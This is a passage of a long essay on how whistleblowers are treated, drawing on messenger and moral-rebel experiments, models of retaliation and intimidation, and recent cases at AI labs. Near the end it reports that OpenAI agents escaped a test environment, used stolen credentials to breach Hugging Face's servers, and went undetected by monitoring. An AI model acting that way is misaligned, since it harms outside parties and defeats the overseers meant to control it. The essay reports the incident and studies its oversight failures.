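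All eleven experiments came from one team, several used imagined situations, and the sums at stake were tiny. A manager who hears that a programme is $2 billion over budget has far more to lose, and may be partly responsible. A whistleblower also chooses to speak, whereas the assistant was following instructions. Still, the experiments show that people can dislike an accurate messenger even when nobody has done anything wrong.

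People are often reluctant to deliver bad news, which may mean they expect this reaction. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect in 1970, after finding that students were more willing to tell another student about a phone call when the caller had good news. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, called the finding robust and ran three more studies. Dibble's *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, which reports an experiment with 309 participants, suggests that people hesitate partly out of private discomfort and concern for the recipient, and not only to protect their image. Even doctors often play down how serious bad news is because they fear the patient will lose hope, according to *Physicians' Lived Experience of Breaking Bad News in Clinical Practice*.

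In an organisation, this reluctance may make things worse for whoever finally speaks plainly. John and colleagues found that people dislike a messenger more when the bad news is unexpected, and the accurate version will surprise executives if each layer of management below them has softened the news.

Being right may not help much either. *Shooting the messenger* (2013), a different paper with the same main title, found that people reject an outsider's criticism of their group however good the argument is, but are more open to criticism from a fellow member. A whistleblower starts as a member but may lose that standing by going outside the organization. Top Air Force officials came to regard Ernest Fitzgerald as Senator Proxmire's man, and after that the accuracy of his figures may have mattered little to them.

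### People who refuse to go along

Unlike someone reading out a number from a hat, a whistleblower often accuses colleagues who knew about the problem and kept quiet, or who took part in it. *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) tested how people react to someone whose refusal implies that they themselves did wrong.

In the first of four studies, participants who had made a speech that contradicted their own views disliked a person who had refused on principle to make it. People who had not taken part preferred the person who refused to someone who had obeyed.

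*Do-gooder derogation* (2011) describes another study, which used a line-up of burglary suspects in which the obvious culprit was the only African American. Participants who only judged other people's choices preferred someone who refused to choose and called the task "offensive" over someone who accused the Black suspect. Participants who had already accused him themselves preferred the accuser. The researchers traced their dislike of the refuser to their belief that the refuser would not like them. The dislike was weaker among those who had a chance to affirm their own worth.

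The refusal was the same for both groups, so the difference came from what the participants themselves had done. This may explain part of a disagreement that Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) describe in the research on people who object to unethical conduct at work. Some studies of punishment suggest that an objector reaffirms the group's shared values and that observers respond well. This finding and the finding that people dislike objectors can both be right if the admirers are mostly people who had no part in the conduct.

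The same split appears in the case histories. Legislators who hear a disclosure usually had nothing to do with the wrongdoing, so they can admire the witness freely, but the managers who decide whether the witness keeps their job may well have been involved. Senators defended the two Thiokol engineers, while people inside the company resented them for years. Similar resentment may also have made life harder for the drug company insiders who refused to take part in illegal marketing while their colleagues' sales rose.

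### What an investigation does to a job application

A low likeability rating is much less serious than a lost career. In *Employment Harm from Disclosure of Investigations of Workplace Misconduct and Sexual Harassment*, Hersch and Viscusi (2026) measured something closer to a lost career by asking whether people would object to calling back a job applicant whom a previous employer had investigated.

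In July 2024 the researchers surveyed 3,568 US adults from an online panel, nearly all of them employed. Respondents imagined qualified applicants for a vacancy in their own work group. The organisation required applicants to report any misconduct investigation from the previous three years. Respondents rated their opposition to a callback from 0 ("definitely not oppose") to 100 ("definitely oppose"). Half of them considered general misconduct and half sexual harassment. Within each half, some people rated all four outcomes, and others rated just one, assigned at random.

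The table gives the average opposition for general misconduct.

| What the applicant reported | Rated all four, after exclusions (742 people) | Rated all four, everyone (890 people) | Rated one outcome (about 224 people each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allegations | 4.1 | 16.5 | 12.9 |
| Investigated and fully cleared | 12.1 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| Investigated, insufficient evidence | 40.0 | 41.6 | 52.5 |
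| Investigated and suspended | 82.7 | 72.3 | 76.1 |

The headline figures, in the first column of numbers, exclude the 17% of respondents who objected more to an applicant with a clean record than to one an employer had suspended. These respondents had probably read the scale backwards. In the headline figures, an investigation that fully cleared the applicant still raised opposition by 8 points. The increase was 5 points with everyone included and 9.5 among people who rated only one outcome. The penalty appears in all three analyses, but its size is uncertain. For sexual harassment, opposition after the same exclusions was 16 for cleared applicants and 50 where the evidence was insufficient.

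After the exclusions, respondents with a role in hiring rated applicants cleared of general misconduct more harshly than other respondents did (14.1 against 9.3). They were also slightly harsher towards applicants with no allegations, but the extra penalty for having been investigated was still larger among them, at 9 points against 6.6.

Employers sometimes respond to a disclosure by investigating the person who made it. These findings suggest that such an investigation can hurt the person's prospects even if it finds nothing, and even if the next employer has never heard of the disclosure. The old employer also decides how to word the outcome. Since a finding of insufficient evidence raised opposition by 25 to 40 points, an employer could harm a whistleblower without inventing any misconduct.

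News of an investigation can spread even when no one is formally required to report it. Hersch and Viscusi point out that colleagues interviewed as witnesses know who is under investigation but may never learn the result. Some employers also ask applicants directly. In February 2026 the University of California, Santa Barbara, advertised for a dean and required finalists to disclose whether they had left a job during a misconduct investigation or filed an appeal with a previous employer. A whistleblower who had fought a reprisal might have to answer yes to both.

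The evidence is indirect, since none of the imaginary applicants was a whistleblower and respondents did not know what any of them had supposedly done. A recruiter who knew that an investigation had followed a disclosure might dismiss it as a reprisal, or might treat the disclosure as a second reason for caution. Respondents had no interview or references, and the scenario offered them plenty of other qualified candidates. A score of 12 out of 100 does not mean a 12% chance of rejection. Hersch and Viscusi acknowledge that employers do not yet normally require applicants to report past investigations.

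A direct test would ask recruiters to judge applicants who were identical except that some had reported wrongdoing in an earlier job. Hersch and Viscusi knew of no previous study of how misconduct investigations affect the people investigated. They review related research on groups such as people with criminal records, congressional staff whose employers were involved in scandals, and Hollywood artists on the anti-communist blacklist of the 1950s, whose associates also suffered at work. They decided against sending out fictitious applications because real applicants would be unlikely to mention an investigation on a CV. That would be less of a problem in a study of whistleblowers, since a CV could plausibly mention testimony to a committee.

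### Dislike, deterrence and distrust

Managers may punish an accurate whistleblower because they dislike the person, as participants in the experiments disliked the messengers. They may also do it to warn other employees, or because they honestly believe that someone who took the organisation's business to outsiders is disloyal or unreliable.

The case histories show signs of all these motives. The White House aide Alexander Butterfield faulted Fitzgerald's loyalty, which suggests distrust, but his advice to let Fitzgerald "bleed" sounds more like dislike. Many colleagues of the Hanford engineer Walter Tamosaitis took his basement cubicle as a warning, whether or not anyone intended it as one.

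Each motive predicts different behaviour.

| Situation | If the motive is dislike | If the motive is deterrence | If the motive is distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other staff will never learn of the punishment | Managers still punish | Managers have no reason to punish | Managers still punish |
| A manager with no part in the wrongdoing takes over | Punishment eases | Punishment continues | Punishment may continue |
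| An audit confirms the disclosure | Little change | Little change, or harsher punishment | Punishment eases if managers doubted the person's judgement, but not if they doubted the person's loyalty |
| The employer can move the person away from confidential work at the same pay and rank | Managers want to go further | Managers want a more visible penalty | Managers are satisfied |

An experiment could test the first prediction by having 400 people each play a manager whose subordinate has correctly reported false accounts to a regulator. Half would be told that other staff will see what they decide about the subordinate's pay, and the rest that the decision will stay secret. If 40% cut the pay when others can see and 38% cut it in secret, deterrence would explain very little of the punishment. If only 10% cut it in secret, deterrence would explain most of it.

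The researchers could then vary whether the manager had personally signed the false accounts. Monin and colleagues' results suggest that managers who had signed would be harsher. If managers were harsh only because they doubted the subordinate's discretion, signing should make little difference, so a large difference would be evidence of resentment.

Existing records are weaker evidence. In the 2010 survey, federal employees reported shunning by co-workers or managers more often than any other reprisal. Co-workers gain little from deterring future whistleblowers, so their shunning looks more like dislike than deterrence, though some may have been afraid to be seen with the whistleblower. Thiokol's reversal is harder to interpret, because once Congress threatened its contracts, a resentful employer would probably have restored the engineers' duties just as a calculating one would.

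The motives are also hard to separate within one person. According to Warren, participants in one of the messenger experiments judged people who brought bad news to be less competent as well as less likeable. A manager who resents a whistleblower may therefore sincerely believe that the person is bad at the job. Officials who say an appraisal was honest may be giving their real opinion without knowing how they formed it.

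### From a laboratory to an organisation

Participants in these experiments gave their ratings alone and had no power over anyone's job. An organisation usually takes months to remove somebody, and the decision passes through managers, personnel staff and lawyers. This process can restrain a hostile manager, because a lawyer may warn that retaliation is illegal and insist on waiting. It can also help the manager if the lawyer advises documenting the person's faults until a dismissal looks routine.

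Small amounts of dislike for the bearer of bad news can add up over time. One manager gives them a slightly lower appraisal, another picks someone else for a promotion, and a third puts them on a redundancy list. None of these decisions has to be extreme, and each manager may believe their own was fair.

Participants were also judging strangers, whereas colleagues may have known a whistleblower for years and have good reason to trust the person's motives. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Simple Way to Make Giving Feedback Easier* draws on John's research to advise stating good intentions before criticising a colleague. This is sensible for an awkward conversation, but it would probably do little for a witness whose evidence could lose the company a contract.

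The laboratory results are most relevant to treatment that needs nobody's approval, such as shunning or a grudging appraisal, and less relevant to dismissals. Air Force staff first listed ways to remove Fitzgerald about a year before his removal took effect. Anger may have prompted the list, but the people who carried out the plan had plenty of time to reconsider.

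## What one punished witness does to the next disclosure

Colleagues who see a whistleblower punished learn something about what could happen to them if they speak up, even if they never find out whether the manager acted from dislike, distrust or a wish to frighten others. Whether this keeps them quiet depends on what else they have to gain or lose.

### When it makes sense to speak

A simple rule describes the choice. An employee who knows of wrongdoing speaks if

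p × V + R > q × L + C

The table defines each term and gives assumed values for two invented employees. Both earn $90,000 a year, and one also holds $2 million in company shares that the employer could cancel.

| Term | Meaning | Mid-level employee | Employee with equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | How much speaking raises the chance that someone corrects the problem | 30% | 30% |
| V | What the correction is worth to the discloser, in money | Unknown | Unknown |
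| R | Expected reward: the chance of receiving one times its size | $0 | $0 |
| q | Chance of retaliation | 30% | 30% |
| L | Loss if retaliation happens | $100,000 | $2.1 million |
| C | Costs that come with speaking in any case | $30,000 | $30,000 |

V is the most the employee would personally pay to have the problem fixed. The $100,000 loss is about 1.1 years' pay, because the whistleblowers Dey and colleagues traced averaged 1.1 years between jobs. The certain costs are $12,000 for a lawyer and 400 hours of the employee's time at $45 an hour. Peace of mind from having spoken, whatever the result, would reduce these certain costs.

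The 30% chance of a correction is close to a result in Vie (2020), *How should researchers cope with the ethical demands of discovering research misconduct?* Among academics who described a case of misconduct they knew about, 79 had reported it. In 25 of those cases (32%), the wrongdoer faced consequences and the damage was repaired. The 32% is only a rough guide, since 5.4% of invited researchers took part and Vie relied on their accounts.

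Under this rule, the smallest V at which the mid-level employee would speak is (30% × $100,000 + $30,000) ÷ 30%, or $200,000. For the employee with equity, it is $2.2 million.

| Change | Mid-level employee speaks if V exceeds | Employee with equity speaks if V exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $2.2 million |
| Chance of correction doubles to 60% | $100,000 | $1.1 million |
| Risk of retaliation disappears | $100,000 | $100,000 |
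| Risk of retaliation doubles to 60% | $300,000 | $4.3 million |
| Risk doubles and chance of correction halves to 15% | $600,000 | $8.6 million |

For the mid-level employee, the chance of a correction matters most. Doubling it has the same effect as abolishing retaliation, which fits the surveys in which federal employees most often said they stayed silent because nothing would be done. For the employee with equity, the size of the loss matters most. Even if speaking were certain to fix the problem, the correction would have to be worth $660,000 to this person, whereas protecting the shares alone would lower the figure to $200,000. If a contract automatically cancelled the shares whenever their owner spoke, the employee would be certain to lose the $2 million, and the figure would rise to nearly $6.9 million. One former AI lab researcher has risked about $2 million in this way.

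A colleague's punishment raises q, and usually L. It deters the next disclosure most when the first one achieved nothing, because p then falls too. But a witness can lose a job and colleagues can still see the problem get fixed. If they then doubled their estimates of both the risk and the chance of a correction, the mid-level employee's figure would fall from $200,000 to $150,000, while the other employee's would barely change.

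Few people make this calculation before speaking up, and many would refuse to assign a value to a colleague's safety. The rule still helps work out which changes would affect which people most.

### How a threat can stop reports at no cost

The rule treats the risk of retaliation as fixed, but a guilty boss can raise it on purpose. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel modelled this in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, an employee can report a possibly guilty boss to an investigator, and the boss can threaten to punish the employee if the investigator steps in.

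Suppose a regulator oversees 100 offices, each with one boss and one employee who would know if the boss were stealing. The regulator investigates an office only after a report, so a boss who sees an investigator arrive knows who called. The boss can therefore threaten to punish the employee for reporting. If the threat works, the employee stays silent, nobody investigates, and the boss never has to carry it out.

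Now suppose the regulator investigates 60% of the offices with a report and 20% of those without one. If ten employees report, the regulator investigates six of their offices and 18 of the other 90. A boss who blames the employee for one of these 24 investigations has only a 25% chance of being right. The boss can punish someone who probably kept quiet, and risk losing a useful worker or facing a lawsuit. Or the boss can do nothing, which makes the next threat harder to believe.

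Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that an investigator who responds too closely to reports stops people from making them. A successful policy has to make it harder to infer from an investigation that someone reported. A regulator couldn't decently ignore a report of imminent danger, but it could also investigate offices that nobody had reported. If ten offices were reported and it investigated all of them along with 18 others, a boss who blamed an employee would have only a 36% chance of being right.

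The auditor Diem-Thi Le needed this kind of protection. If investigators had also asked her supervisor about 40 audits she had never worked on, the supervisor would have found it much harder to identify her.

The model also explains why reports can fall while wrongdoing rises. Suppose that 20 of the 100 bosses steal in the first year and eight of them intimidate their employees, so the regulator receives 12 reports. The regulator then promises to investigate every report and nothing else. The next year 30 bosses steal, 26 of them intimidate their employees, and only four reports arrive. So an agency that receives fewer disclosures after a witness is dismissed can't assume that conditions have improved. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* concludes that investigators can still use unverified reports to judge a policy if they allow for the policy's effect on who reports.

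### Testing deniability

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in a telephone survey about harassment at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. According to VoxDev, a website on development economics, the survey asked 2,245 workers about their direct supervisors. Some workers answered in the ordinary way. For others, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so nobody who saw the record could tell whether a particular worker had complained.

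With this protection, reports of physical harassment rose by 290% from 1.5%, which implies that about 6% of workers reported it. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271%, from 1.8% to nearly 7%, and reports of threatening behaviour rose by 45%, from 9.9% to about 14%. A later summary by González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues adds that building rapport with workers and leaving out which team they belonged to did not increase reporting.

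Researchers can recover the true rate of complaints because they know how many false ones they added. If the survey turns 20% of "no" answers into complaints and 24.8% of all records show a complaint, the real rate is (24.8% − 20%) ÷ (100% − 20%), or 6%. An employer can use the method to measure a problem and get an idea of where to investigate, but can't discipline a supervisor based on one record, since it may be false.

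Random audits might provide similar cover. Muço (2019), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, proposed that they could encourage whistleblowers by letting them deny having reported and by making it more likely that somebody listens.

Waiting for several people to accuse the same person can fail to protect each of them. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, modelled a court that adds accusations together to judge whether a defendant committed at least one offence, and punishes severely if so. In their model, when witnesses fear retaliation, their reports can become almost worthless as evidence, and offences remain frequent.

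These methods are most useful before a public hearing, when a committee or regulator is deciding where to look and may be able to find the evidence without naming anyone. They cannot help a witness at the hearing itself, who cannot deny having spoken.

### What people do when the risks change

Researchers have studied events that changed either the risks or the rewards of reporting for many employees at once, because it would be unethical to punish whistleblowers at random to see how their colleagues react.

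Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) examined large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After the increases, employees filed more complaints with the workplace safety regulator, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effects were mainly in firms where retaliation was more likely, judging by poor relations with employees, weak internal controls and weak monitoring. This suggests that employees had kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs, though such firms may also have had more violations to report.

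A cut in benefits should have the opposite effect. Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied harassment complaints to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination. In their model, as in the rule above, a worker reports once the expected gains exceed the expected losses, and the threshold shifts with unemployment and benefits. After North Carolina halved its unemployment insurance, complaints became over 30% more selective, meaning a larger share had merit. Dahl and Knepper also found that the share with merit rose by 0.5–0.7% for each percentage point increase in unemployment. They infer that more victims with weaker evidence or less serious cases were staying silent.

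Other evidence concerns the chance that a reported problem will be corrected. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator that also enforces whistleblower laws, usually announces a penalty in a press release only if it exceeds about $40,000. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) used this cutoff to study 554 press releases between 2003 and 2023. It compared counties where a penalty was somewhat above the threshold with counties in the same state where a penalty in the same industry fell below it. In the six months after a press release, safety tips about nearby workplaces in that industry rose by about 15%, which is 0.72 extra tips per press release, or roughly 400 in total.

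Tips rose when the press release mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme and when news outlets covered the release. The increase was larger when a whistleblower had prompted the original inspection, which suggests that seeing OSHA act on tips encouraged employees. But some may have just learned that they could call OSHA, or that a practice at their own workplace was illegal. Tips about the kind of violation in the press release increased, while tips on unrelated subjects did not.

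The increase also came mainly from states with high union membership, where employees probably had less to fear from retaliation. This fits the rule, because a modest rise in the chance of a correction changes few decisions if the expected loss is still too large. States with strong unions differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

The effect disappeared after about six months. People may remember a dismissed colleague for longer, but neither this study nor the one on unemployment benefits measured how many people stop reporting after they see somebody punished. The deterrent effect of one punished witness is therefore an inference from how employees respond to other changes in risk.

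When one anonymous whistleblower is exposed, many employees who never knew that person can apparently come to fear the same. Heese and Leonelli cite an earlier survey by Leonelli of almost 4,000 employees, in which 28% had seen or experienced a case where an anonymous whistleblower's identity came out, but 59% believed that their own identity would come out if they reported anonymously.

An employer's reassurance may not repair the damage. The American Accounting Association described an experiment in which explicit promises that whistleblowers would not face retaliation had the opposite of their intended effect. Such a promise may remind people of a danger they had not been thinking about.

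### Intentions and actions

Most research on what makes people speak up has measured intentions. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies with 289,458 participants. In 54% of the studies, participants said what they would do in an imaginary case. In 32% they gave their general views, and in only 14% they answered questions about past events.

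The findings often conflict. Of the studies that found a difference between men and women, five found that women were more willing to report and seven found that men were. One study found stronger intentions to report among senior staff, while four found them among lower-level employees such as supervisors. Results on moral commitment were more consistent. Six of seven studies found that people who saw the issue as more morally serious were more willing to report it, and the seventh found a partial link.

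A study participant who says "I would report it" about an imaginary case risks no job and needs no lawyer, so the answer mainly reflects how much they value a correction and how they like to see themselves. Intention studies are therefore a reasonable guide to which kinds of wrongdoing people find serious, but a poor guide to how many will report it. In the 1992 survey of federal employees, half of those who had actually seen wrongdoing told nobody beyond friends, family and co-workers.

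Vie's survey of academics gives better evidence of real decisions. Of the 148 who gave a usable account, 24 did nothing, and half of those feared the consequences for themselves. One was a doctoral student whose boss was the suspected wrongdoer. The student expected to lose the chance to finish the degree and believed the university would protect the boss. The survey went only to people who still had a university email address, so it missed the worst outcomes. Vie argues that universities should not make reporting compulsory until they have made it safe and effective.

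### Who still speaks

Punishment changes which people speak as well as how many. Those who still speak are likely to have an unusually high V because they are deeply committed, or an unusually low L because they are rich, close to retirement or have already left. An employee with a grievance may also count harm to the employer as a benefit.

Consider 100 people who know about the same real defect in a product. All the numbers are invented.

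| Group | Know of the defect | Would speak before a colleague's punishment | Would speak afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employees | 80 | 40 | 4 |
| Unusually committed | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Wealthy, retiring or already gone | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Aggrieved | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 57 | 20 |

The share of those willing to speak who have a grievance rises from 11% before the punishment to 30% after it. The defect is just as real, but the company can now more plausibly call its critics bitter or out of touch. It has also silenced most of the ordinary employees who could have confirmed the critics' account and who probably have the most recent documents.

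Some evidence fits this pattern. In the 1983 survey of federal employees, those who had served longest were the most likely to report what they saw. Frances Haugen had savings and had left Facebook before she spoke. The Justice Department called Erez Reuveni a disgruntled former employee, a label it could apply to anyone who loses a job before making a disclosure.

The description is often unfair. Nicholls and colleagues say that most whistleblowers are committed, high-performing employees, rather than resentful poor performers. They base this on earlier research and did not test it themselves. Their claim is also about whistleblowers in general, so aggrieved people could still make up a larger share of whistleblowers where the punishment is severe.

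Giving up a lot to speak can also make a witness more believable. An employee who gives up $2 million is unlikely to be doing it for fun or money. The sacrifice is evidence that the employee is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. A committee also learns nothing from it about the colleagues who knew as much and could not afford to come forward.

### Does some cost keep out bad reports?

Some people think it is useful for reporting to carry some risk. Investigators have limited time, and if reporting were risk-free they might receive a flood of rumours, grudges and complaints from poor performers hoping to avoid dismissal. False accusations also hurt innocent people, whose job prospects may suffer even if an investigation clears them.

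People with strong evidence are more likely to get the problem corrected, so the same threat of retaliation should deter them less than people with weak evidence. Dahl and Knepper's results are consistent with this, since the share of complaints with merit rose when losing a job became more costly.

But the share of complaints with merit can rise even as the number of valid complaints falls. Suppose that an agency receives 200 complaints, of which 50 (25%) have merit. After a cut in benefits it receives 120, of which 39 (32.5%) have merit. The share has risen by 30%, but 11 people with valid complaints no longer report them. To judge whether the cut was worthwhile, we would have to compare what the agency saves by not investigating the other 69 complaints with the harm done by the 11 unreported problems. The cut might be acceptable if those problems were careless expenses claims, but it would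 be terrible if any of them concerned a booster rocket.

The studies that lowered the barriers to reporting give little support to the fear of a flood of weak reports. Higher unemployment benefits led to more detected violations as well as more complaints. OSHA's press releases produced roughly 400 extra tips, about 172 extra inspections prompted by tips and 845 extra violations. That is around 43 inspections per 100 extra tips, compared with federal OSHA's usual 29 per 100. The ratio is approximate because Heese and Leonelli estimated tips and inspections separately, but it gives no sign that the extra tips were worse than usual. Larger rewards for fraud suits did not appear to attract weaker cases either, although Collier's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research suggesting that very large rewards can leave employees with less information to report.

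All three kinds of evidence come from channels where an official checks the claim before acting on it. Lowering barriers to disclosure might do more harm where an accusation goes straight to the public.

Retaliation is a crude way to discourage false reports. It punishes honest and dishonest people alike, and it has the least effect on aggrieved former employees, who have no job left to lose. A penalty for knowingly lying to an inquiry affects only people who lie, provided the inquiry can tell a lie from an honest mistake.

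## The record so far at AI labs

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was a real counterpart to the invented employee with $2 million in company shares. He had to choose between shares of about that value and the freedom to criticise his employer. Since then, employees of several frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have warned executives, legislators and the public about what they saw, and some have lost their jobs.

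### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to handle very powerful AI responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it. Those who refused could lose their vested (already earned) shares, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his stake was worth nearly $2 million.

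The news site Vox reported the terms that May, and OpenAI backed down within days. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the clause embarrassed him and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo had therefore described the agreement accurately, but he had left by choice and his shares were no longer under threat.

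The threat may still have worked on other people. Anyone who signed before May 2024 had given up both the right to criticise OpenAI and the right to explain their silence. As in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, a threat that silences people leaves no incident to count. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people with safety concerns.

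That month, five senators questioned OpenAI about its agreements and about share sales in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024). OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees can usually sell them only at events the company arranges. A critic excluded from those events usually has no way to turn their shares into cash.

Anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from contacting regulators. Others said the company had rushed its safety testing, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*. Stephen Kohn, the complainants' lawyer, called the senators' requests to OpenAI "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect. Because the complainants' names did not appear in the press, outsiders cannot tell what happened to their careers.

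### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Early in 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from a staff forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its AI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that OpenAI told its staff and board in April but did not tell the public, partly because it believed the hacker had no government ties.

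While working at OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies, and shared it with board members. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. By his account, the leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason he was fired rather than just warned. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his departure. As Zvi acknowledges in *OpenAI #8*, the details come from Aschenbrenner himself.

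If OpenAI did make that remark about the memo, it would almost settle why he was fired, because it means he would have kept his job without the memo. But no published document confirms the remark. He was right that OpenAI's security had failed, though the company said it had dealt with the breach before he arrived. He took his warning to the board, not to a regulator or legislature. The dismissal did not ruin him. He founded an investment fund that was managing more than $1.5 billion by 2025.

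### The "Right to Warn" letter and the 2024 Senate hearing

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They asked the labs to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to create an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

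Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee to sign by name worked at Google DeepMind. The signatories asked for protection and alleged little specific wrongdoing that an audit could confirm. Still, two Massachusetts Democrats, Warren and Trahan, cited reporting on the insiders' warnings in a letter to Altman that summer.

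On 17 September 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard four former insiders. William Saunders, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI that February, made the most specific allegation. He testified that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him and hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced AI systems. The 2023 breach makes this more plausible, but the hacker did not steal those systems, and no official body has confirmed Saunders's claim.

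The other witnesses were Helen Toner, who had left OpenAI's board after its failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023, David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google. None of the four still worked at the lab they were describing, so they could not lose a job there for testifying. Toner was working at a Georgetown University research centre and became its interim executive director in 2025. Mitchell was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Google had dismissed her in 2021, while she was gathering evidence about its treatment of a colleague, and said she had moved confidential files out of the company. OpenAI gave a similar reason for firing Aschenbrenner, and gave one again for a firing in 2026.

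### A dismissal in January 2026

In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company over claims that it had tried to intimidate a small nonprofit. Writing in a personal capacity, he began "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career", as quoted in Fortune's *A 3 person policy non profit that worked on California's AI* (2025).

Three months later OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Landymore quotes her reply in *OpenAI fires safety exec opposed adult mode*: "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false."

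OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister after a leave of absence and within weeks of her objections, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws. If a statute covered her, timing this close would help her through the first stage of a retaliation claim. It would not rebut a genuine finding of discrimination, and neither the complaint nor the investigation is public. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* relied, like most coverage, on a Wall Street Journal story with anonymous sources. Beiermeister objected internally to a product decision, so her case also lacks a received disclosure.

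### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for a task.

Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The New York Times reported this account, and House Democrats cited the report in a letter that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

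OpenAI's own technical report, published on 26 August, supports the warning. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, and that its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs, including an alarm that a monitoring tool raised about suspicious activity on 27 June. Part of the failure was therefore that people did not act on what the tools had found.

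On 29 October OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the incident, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers who know what happened have an easier job than those watching a test live, so the replay exaggerates what better monitoring would have achieved in July. The result still suggests that the two employees had identified a fixable problem.

Their warning is the most strongly confirmed of any from an AI lab, because the company's own investigation confirmed it. But they gave the warning to executives, and no official body received it at the time. OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered questions from House Democrats on 31 August.

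### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety staff, around the start of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

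On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and gave further details on social media.

| Person | Reason the person says OpenAI gave | The person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, which implied a leak | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed |
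| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the accident within minutes |

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It told reporters that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also said each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

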